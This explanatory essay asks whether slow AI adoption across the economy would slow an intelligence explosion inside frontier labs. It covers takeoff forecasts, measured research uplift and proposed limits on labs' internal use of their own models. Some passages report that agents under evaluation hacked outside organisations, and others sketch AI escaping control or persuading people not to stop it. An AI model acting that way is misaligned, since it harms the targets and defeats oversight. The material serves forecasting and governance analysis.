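# Why slow adoption of AI across the economy may not slow an intelligence explosion inside AI labs

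## The case that slow adoption limits what AI can do to the world

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving their own successors. Some researchers think one could start within years inside the few companies, or labs, that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would end in superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

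Other researchers expect AI to change the world over decades, mainly because diffusion is slow. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, including the changes in work, rules and organisation that its use requires. If AI has to go through that process before it changes much, societies have time to adjust. Their opponents answer that an intelligence explosion only requires a few labs to adopt AI, and that those labs face few obstacles. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what the proponents of slow change claim about the labs, which is less than one might expect.

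### From a new method to a changed economy

The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to transform the economy as those did, but they reject the idea that it will do so suddenly.

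*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from technical advance to social effect into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that people and firms can use. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use such a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and with a disruptive technology it may require firms to reorganise and legislators to rewrite laws. Narayanan's slides on the paper give an example from programming. The language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the innovation, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Diffusion would be "extreme personalization", which presumably means software that fits each user.

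Each stage has its own speed limit, and speeding up the first does little to speed up the last. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the habits of individual users, which change slowly but predictably, from reforms that need many parties to act together, whose timing nobody can predict. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

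The estimate of decades comes from history, mainly from the economic historian Paul David's work on electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric dynamos made no visible difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which required different ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Firms could only find out what worked by experimenting.

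Unlike electricity, a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and think it has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they insist that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT's "thinking" models, for example, work through a problem before they answer. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered them, hardly anyone had changed their habits to use them, and fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day.

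### How far AI has spread

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence suggests that AI is adopted most slowly in work where mistakes hurt people. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of predictive models to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems still use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. Few use more complex machine-learning methods, and none uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons. That is plausible, but the list doesn't show whether institutions are slow to adopt better tools or haven't found any.

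Their example of what can go wrong is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, developed the program and found it accurate in its own validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One cause was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The program was partly predicting the diagnosis from the treatment, but an early warning has to come before treatment starts.

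The two-thirds figure comes from University of Michigan researchers who tested the program at their own hospital and found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Epic disputed the result, objecting that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their patients and had defined sepsis differently. The case gives hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly, but it is weaker evidence that they do, because the hospital was already using the program when the researchers tested it.

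Outside such high-stakes work, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the difference between trying AI and depending on it. A survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in August 2024. Most used it only occasionally, so it was used in between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by perhaps 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The survey also found that Americans had taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer, with 40% of adults using it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that buyers may have used them for many more hours, so AI adoption could even be the slower of the two when measured by intensity of use.

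Those numbers are now history. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) tabulates the results. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US businesses with employees said that they had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. The share had been 17.3% in November 2025. In October the Bureau changed its question, and the first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%. (As Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains, an executive order now makes the Bureau ask firms about "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI in general. The answers have nothing to do with superintelligence in the sense above.)

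A quarter of firms is a low figure partly because most firms are small. Willison calculates that, on average, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI over the six surveys to early October. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that the 18% of firms that used AI last winter employed 32% of workers.

Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that this figure covers only businesses whose transactions the payments company Ramp can see, not all American firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that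 69% of firms were using AI.

More than two thirds of the same executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over three years. AI use was therefore still widespread but light in early 2026, as it had been in 2024. This may not last. The Census figure rose by seven points in less than a year, and an executive's weekly hours of use are a poor measure of AI that works through long tasks unattended. For now, the evidence favors the view that the wider economy has absorbed AI slowly.

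### What the argument covers

None of these figures measures how fast the labs are improving their models, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on that speed because it is about the effects of AI. They call it "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because in their view both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when labs develop it. They think a sudden leap in capability is quite possible, but companies would still have to turn it into products, and offices and hospitals would still have to adopt them.

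Narayanan and Kapoor extend this argument to AI that improves itself. They argue that many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, in regulation, access to data and equipment, and whether anyone lets it act, and that a better technical design removes none of them. They also doubt that superintelligence, as people usually picture it, is a coherent idea. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that humans have always gained it by adopting new tools, including AI. They therefore compare AI alone with people using AI. For instance, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting elections.

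Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest, with less confidence, that there may be limits to how fast AI methods can improve. The number of papers on AI doubles in under two years, but researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, and the field neglected neural networks for decades. A study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas are less likely to break through in fields that publish more papers. Hardware and cost hold back some lines of work, and companies have become more secretive about their results. This evidence is suggestive at best. Citation patterns are evidence of how often a field replaces its central ideas, but a lab can make its models far more capable without replacing any. Narayanan and Kapoor seem aware of this, since they allow that AI research done by AI could perhaps bring "unbounded speedups in methods", though they think a gradual increase in automation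 is more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote to the later guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process in which each generation of AI builds a better one. This seems to conflict with their argument, which is supposed to hold at any speed of technical progress. The two are consistent if the footnote is about their confidence in their premises. If AI did start improving itself, they would already have misjudged something, and they might also have misjudged the strength of the outside limits. Even so, the footnote makes what happens inside the labs more relevant to their view than the main text suggests.

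### The opposing scenario and the common ground

Two weeks before the essay came out, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional lab called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's advantage comes from internal deployment, a lab's use of its own models for its own work, often before the public can use them. It uses its models for AI research, aiming for AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. In early 2026, AI help lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. In January 2027 it has a model that can triple the pace, which it withholds from the public. A successor outdoes the best human programmers in March, and by September another outdoes the best human researchers, so that a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes a week. If the lab then races on, superintelligence arrives in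 December. A cheaper version of the March model goes on sale only in July, and the public first hears of the September model through a leak in October. The scenario includes slow institutions too, as procurement rules make the Department of Defense slow to adopt AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AI of this kind. Their median estimates were somewhat later, and they thought the events of that year could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

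In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, and Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who had brought the group together. Much of the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), concerns "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything humans can do, only faster and more cheaply.

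Both sides agree that before strong AGI, AI behaves more or less as a normal technology. Industries hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them. The same holds for AI research. When AI takes over one part of the process, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up, but not dramatically. Both sides therefore expect a lab that has automated some of its work to move somewhat faster. The *AI 2027* side adds that AI might stop being normal a little before the first strong AGI. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

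Kapoor and colleagues also agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. The whole group holds that rapid gains in capability made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because outsiders could not oversee the work or coordinate a response. Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement on this point is notable because they think risk arises mainly from deployment.

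Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about whether a lab could build strong AGI at all. They regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, which no lab can produce by making its language models larger. In their view, AI would have to learn from use in the real world, and its progress would be limited by how fast that use allowed it to learn. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research, and a lab can attempt that automation internally.

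## Why adoption by a few labs could be enough

The most direct answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the AI 2027 scenario. It disputes six of their theses, and only a few paragraphs concern the labs. In those paragraphs, the group lists who has to adopt AI for it to matter: the labs themselves, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. The group expects other people and companies to adopt AI too, but its case rests mostly on these three.

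The labs matter most because their own use of AI would drive the intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project thinks that worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside labs, because labs face little regulation, are unusually good at using AI, and have no particular barrier to using their latest models. It adds that labs already use these models and that some are open about their aims. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use to speed up AI research.

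Labs avoid most of the work that made factories slow to electrify. A lab makes the technology itself, it already does most of its work on computers, and the employees who have to change their habits built the model.

### A second claim, which the argument can do without

The AI Futures Project also claims that AI is spreading unusually fast through society as a whole. In its view, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals choosing a sepsis program, when the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Individuals don't wait for their institutions. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a White House aide could have worked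 out a tariff policy with a chatbot in one session. (Some news outlets suspected in April 2025 that someone had, because popular chatbots recommended the same odd formula. The government denied it.)

This claim is the weaker of the two. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has adopted AI, but the hospital still works as it did before. Most of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported light use and no effect on productivity. The argument about labs would still hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor were entirely right about the rest of the economy. Hospitals, courts and factories could go without AI for 30 years, and a lab could still use its best model to build a better one, provided it could pay for the computers.

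The date of the first superintelligence depends on the fastest lab, so slow adoption of AI in the rest of the economy may not delay it. A few fast adopters would barely change the economy's productivity, though, because that depends on what typical firms do.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument about labs has five premises:

1. The process in which AI improves AI needs only a few adopters.
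2. Labs adopt new AI quickly.
3. Automating AI research makes AI progress much faster.
4. The resulting capability is broad, and a lab can reach it without new data or money from outside.
5. That capability can then affect the world outside the lab.

The AI Futures Project doesn't set out these claims this way, and it argues for some much more than others. Most of what it says about labs supports the claim that they adopt quickly. That claim still looks right, although labs have since slowed themselves down in some ways. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It has also delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. Delays of weeks or months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, but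 they are much shorter than the decades that diffusion can take elsewhere.

The group spends little time arguing that a few adopters are enough, and the point needs little argument. A handful of companies do most of the research at the frontier, so when they change how they work, most of that research changes too. In the AI 2027 scenario, a single lab is enough.

This part of the essay assumes that automation makes progress much faster and refers readers to the group's separate takeoff forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that automation will increase gradually. The group agrees that the curve will be smooth but expects it to become very steep, like the face of Mount Everest. The comparison shows that a gradual increase can still become steep, but not that this one will.

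There is also some evidence against a steep curve soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A lab could still gain a lot from AI that handles only the well-defined parts of research, but both sides already expected such gains to come before strong AGI.

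The premise about breadth and outside inputs is also mostly an assumption. Elsewhere in the essay, the group argues that future AI could learn from much less data, but it doesn't discuss who pays for the work in its paragraphs on labs. The group does give brief reasons for the last premise, that capability can leave the lab. Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis directly challenges that premise.

### Which comes first

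Even if all five premises are true, slow diffusion could be reassuring if superintelligence took long enough to arrive, because society would have years of experience with AI in ordinary jobs before any lab had far more capable AI. In June 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimated the relevant delays in *My AI Opinions* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a much lower bar than the "strong AGI" of the joint essay. He gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034 and measures several delays from its arrival. The diffusion gap lasts until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, so it includes the time needed to release the AI, satisfy regulators and train it for particular uses. The superhuman gap lasts until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though not necessarily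 the same AI in each field. A further gap lasts until AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories.

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | no figure |
| AI surpasses top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
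| AI could produce a century of technology in a year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

Alexander deliberately omits this figure because he thinks other changes will have made the concept of diffusion obsolete by then. He bases the ten-year median on signs that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer, which took about 20 years to be adopted in most jobs after it became invaluable for them. AI could shorten this gap by doing the work of an IT department and installing itself. Almost all of the probability he puts on more than ten years comes from the possibility that regulation will slow adoption.

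His case for a short superhuman gap relies partly on chess and Go, where programs went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. Those examples favour his case because a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time, which isn't possible in most fields where people become geniuses.

Alexander concludes from his medians that AI will probably surpass the geniuses before AI of ordinary human ability has finished diffusing. He gives no probability, but we can roughly estimate one from his figures. Suppose each gap follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), which suits delays that can't be negative but could be very long. With medians of 10 years for the diffusion gap and 4 years for the superhuman gap, his other figures imply that the logarithms of the gaps have standard deviations of about 1.79 and 1.71 respectively.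 If the gaps are independent, the difference between their logarithms has a mean of ln(10/4) ≈ 0.92 and a standard deviation of √(1.79² + 1.71²) ≈ 2.47. The probability that the superhuman gap is shorter is then Φ(0.92/2.47) ≈ 64%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Alexander's figures leave a chance of more than one in three that AI will do half of knowledge work first. The gaps probably aren't independent. AI that is smarter than any human should be good at getting itself adopted, and a shortage of computing power would slow down both processes. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the gaps raises the 64% to 70%, and a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 80%. The gaps could also move in opposite directions, for example if the sudden arrival of superhuman AI frightened governments into restricting its use. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the figure to 62%. The result is therefore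 fairly robust to correlation, but it depends on one person's guesses, and Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model.

Alexander is more cautious about a century of technology in a year. That gap has the same median as the diffusion gap, so the same calculation gives even odds on which is shorter, whatever the correlation. He says technology normally advances because many people tinker with the latest tools until they have the insights for the next ones. If new tools take more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a century of such steps into one year. He replies that technological progress has already sped up by many orders of magnitude since ancient times, so it must be able to speed up further, but he concedes that diffusion could still limit it. A lab could thus have AI that outthinks every human physicist while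 factories and power stations elsewhere change at closer to the usual speed.

### From the lab to the world

Narayanan and Kapoor originally objected that AI has its effects when people deploy it. Kapoor and colleagues restated a version of this objection in November 2026, when they announced the research organisation STABL. They now stress that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. But they still think the pace of human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will limit how fast society changes. They describe as "technological determinism" the view that superintelligence will transform society on its own by overcoming every obstacle. They say AI executives hold this view and, to their surprise, so do some of the industry's strongest critics.

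Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Superintelligence might discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might change. So they agree with their opponents that such obstacles can be reduced, but disagree about how much superintelligence could do to reduce them.

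The AI Futures Project argues that adoption by the government and the military would be enough, even if AI didn't spread through the economy. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year before anything similar happens in the AI 2027 scenario. These facts make it hard to argue that the state will be the last to adopt AI, though they don't show that officials or officers depend on it.

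The group also expects superintelligence to remove obstacles itself, for instance by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". That would take persuasion, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, given how far the most charismatic people exceed the average. Nobody has evidence about how persuasive a superintelligence would be. But the prediction may not apply here, because an official who follows good advice about which rules to scrap isn't acting against their own interests.

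Persuasion can't make a disease run its course faster so that a trial can end early, or build a factory. The group acknowledges that industry presents more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, and claims only that these barriers can be overcome.

Alexander doesn't think a lab could do everything alone either. He considers a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks AI would probably have to be superhuman and widely diffused to reach that point, or capable of the century-in-a-year feat and diffused to some unknown extent. The main shortcut he sees is an AI so persuasive that it could talk people out of stopping it.

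A model can do damage before anyone outside the lab has chosen to use it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still under evaluation and had not been publicly released broke into an outside company. The break-in was, however, far less consequential than a transformation of society.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had in a sense deployed the agents by letting them act. That would preserve the claim that risk comes from deployment but make it much less reassuring, because diffusion takes years, while a lab can deploy a model internally as soon as it finishes training it. On balance, the premise that capability can leave the lab is plausible for hacking, advice to governments and some military uses. It is much weaker for medicine and manufacturing, where slow diffusion would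 still protect people from some harms and deprive them of many benefits.

### Rules that apply before release

If the decisive work happens inside labs, rules that apply only when a company releases a model will miss the critical period. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting how labs use their own models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A lab that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

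Amodei is trying to draw a line within a wide range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters data. At the other, AI would build its own successor without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei says isn't possible yet but may be soon. A waiting period would leave the mundane uses alone and limit the speed of the dangerous ones. If every new model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, a lab could get through at most four to six generations a year, however fast its AI worked. The rule would matter most if new generations would otherwise arrive within weeks of each other.

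Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping Anthropic's control, in which case the waits would delay that by 84 days in total. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by between a year and a year and a half. Both totals are too generous, as Häggström says of the 84 days, because they assume no progress during a wait, but researchers could keep working with the previous model. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. A lab that waited alone might fall behind, which is a reason to put the rule into law.

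Any such law would need someone to judge which models count as significantly more capable and to check how a lab is using them. Regulators can't do that from outside, so Amodei's outline includes embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to work with some.

The European Union already regulates powerful AI models, but it is unclear how far its AI Act applies inside labs. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that these exemptions are narrow. On its reading, a company can put an AI system into service by using it internally, and the research exemption arguably covers only AI that a company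 has trained and deployed exclusively for research. Even this reading leaves a large gap, because a lab that reserved its best model for AI research would have the strongest claim to the exemption, and that model is the most likely to drive an intelligence explosion.

The exemptions now face their first serious test. In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. One of them, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes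 enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market (also reported in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

A model that stayed inside the lab and made research several times faster would not meet the official's condition. But the Commission may go further. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could hold a lab responsible for how it handles a model it has never released.

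## How fast the loop inside a lab could run, and what has been measured

*AI 2027* expects new generations of AI to arrive quickly. It gets this speed by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach the next level of AI without AI help, then dividing that time by the uplift, which is how many times faster the work goes with AI help. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave an example from memory in which three years of human work at an uplift of 5 takes about seven months.

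### The original forecast

The published figures differ slightly. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the lab's best coder but 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A "superhuman AI researcher" does the same for all of the research, including choosing experiments. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, their median estimate was that humans working alone would take four years, not three, to get from one to the other.

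| Step | Humans alone (median) | Uplift during the step | Simulated time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The simulated times are shorter than dividing by the starting uplift would give, because uplift grows during each step. Four years of work at a constant 5x uplift takes 0.8 years. If uplift instead climbs at a steady percentage rate from 5x to 25x as the work proceeds, the same work takes 0.4 years, and the 15% chance of skipping the step lowers the median to about 0.3 years.

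The human-only times add up to 118 years, which the forecast compresses into about one. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, therefore focuses on the uplift figures. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instant only doubles the project's speed.

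Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this by assuming that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They got the 5 by multiplying guesses, such as a factor of 1.5 to 3 for letting one team at a time use most of the lab's chips. The same method gave a speedup of 417 times for the superhuman researcher. That felt too high to them, so they used surveys of AI researchers in two different ways and got 26 and 24.

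The close agreement surprised them, but it is weaker support than it seems because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. They based that factor on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If it is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The human-only times also depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. To get 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI would match a lab's median researcher after 10 years' worth of research and its best researcher after 15. They assumed that equal percentage increases in total research produce equal gains in skill, and they defined the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median. Total research then has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years' worth to about 34. If the step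 from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the answer would be 60 years. Their 80% interval ran from 2.3 to 380 years, and for the last step it ran from 2.4 years to a million. The one-year total is best read as a careful guess, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer acknowledging how much it relies on intuition.

### When progress feeds on itself

That month the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates the feedback loop continuously. It separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Lifland told AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would give an uplift of only about 15x in the model, because the lab would still have limited chips for experiments and nobody would be better at choosing which experiments to run. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so in the model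 a lab with five times the taste makes five times the progress on the same chips. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore come from improvements in taste.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on two numbers concerning software efficiency, which is how much capability a lab gets from a fixed amount of computing power.

- Each tenfold gain in software efficiency produces AI with better taste, which multiplies the lab's research effort by 10^m.
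- Good ideas also become harder to find. For each further tenfold gain, the total amount of research ever done has to grow by a factor of 10^β.

Each tenfold gain therefore requires 10^β times as much new research as the one before, and the lab does that research 10^m times as fast, so each gain takes 10^(β−m) times as long as the one before. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if m is greater than β.

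Suppose m − β is 0.3 and the first tenfold gain takes 12 months. Since 10^−0.3 is about one half, each later gain takes about half as long as the one before it, so the next three take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks. The total stays under 24 months however many gains follow. If m − β is −0.3, each gain takes about twice as long as the last. The first three then take 12, 24 and 48 months, a total of seven years, compared with 21 months in the accelerating case.

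Software can't improve forever, so even the accelerating series has to end. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar condition, in which progress accelerates only if the returns to software research, r (which roughly corresponds to m divided by β), exceed 1. In its model, these returns get worse as software approaches its physical limits, so an explosion can start and later end.

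Nobody has measured m or β well. To estimate m, the AI Futures Project asks researchers how much better the best person at a lab is than the median. It then estimates how fast AI will cross that range, based on how fast AI crossed the human range in other fields. It sets β by fitting the model to the history of AI since the early 2010s. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, because previous studies have used flawed data and models. Labs hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains.

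With the settings Lifland used when the model was released, there was a 38% chance that m exceeded β, and half of the simulations went from an automated coder to superintelligence within five years. An automated coder is AI good enough at coding that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder. Takeoff can be fairly quick even if m doesn't exceed β, because the lab may not need many tenfold gains.

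Lifland's personal forecast is faster than his model's, with a median of two years for the same interval and an 80th percentile of about ten. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, he explained that the difference is mainly due to the model omitting the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the economy in general. Part of the speed in his forecast therefore comes from AI adopted outside the labs, which complicates the argument that slow adoption may not slow an intelligence explosion inside them.

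The August update also added the time a lab needs to train a new model before a better algorithm gives it a better AI researcher, which the earlier version had left out. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In the accelerating example above, five tenfold gains would take just over 23 months. If each gain had to take at least three months, the five would take 27 months, and every further gain would add another three. A third forecaster on the team, worried that the model might lack other delays, made the step from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything take at least six months in a quarter of the simulations.

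### Labs have adopted AI

Labs use AI far more heavily than the executives who average 1.5 hours a week. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to a company securities filing reported by Infobae (October 2026). According to the same filing, daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were over 45 times their 2024 level. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so the trend is more informative than the exact share.

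*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that, of the research tasks OpenAI staff gave to agents that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to delegate, so the rates for research work as a whole could be higher or lower. If researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which is strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers have widely adopted it.

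*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that at Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The evidence therefore supports the premise that labs adopt AI quickly, but that doesn't mean research has accelerated nearly as much. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, has analysed what Anthropic's growing code output implies about uplift. He presents the analysis as his own opinion because others at METR disagree. Kwa points out that if the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit. For instance, if engineers spent half their time coding and every project needed fixed amounts of coding and thinking, making coding instant would let them finish twice as many projects and write twice as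 much code. A 45-fold increase in code output means that engineers no longer use code in the old proportions. They may be testing many ideas they would once have dismissed untested, and most of those ideas could be bad.

### How much faster research has become

The August update made uplift central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive. The group had previously relied on time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised that approach because one assumption about the trend could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

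Estimates of uplift vary widely too. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their coding uplift at a geometric mean of 4x, according to the AI Futures Project. METR found 1.04x to 1.2x in an experiment that randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. This method doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own speed, which are often wrong. But METR thinks its result is too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part when they might have to work without it. The participants were also open-source developers rather than lab staff with the newest models. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Lifland that METR can no longer really measure uplift this way because nobody wants to give up AI.

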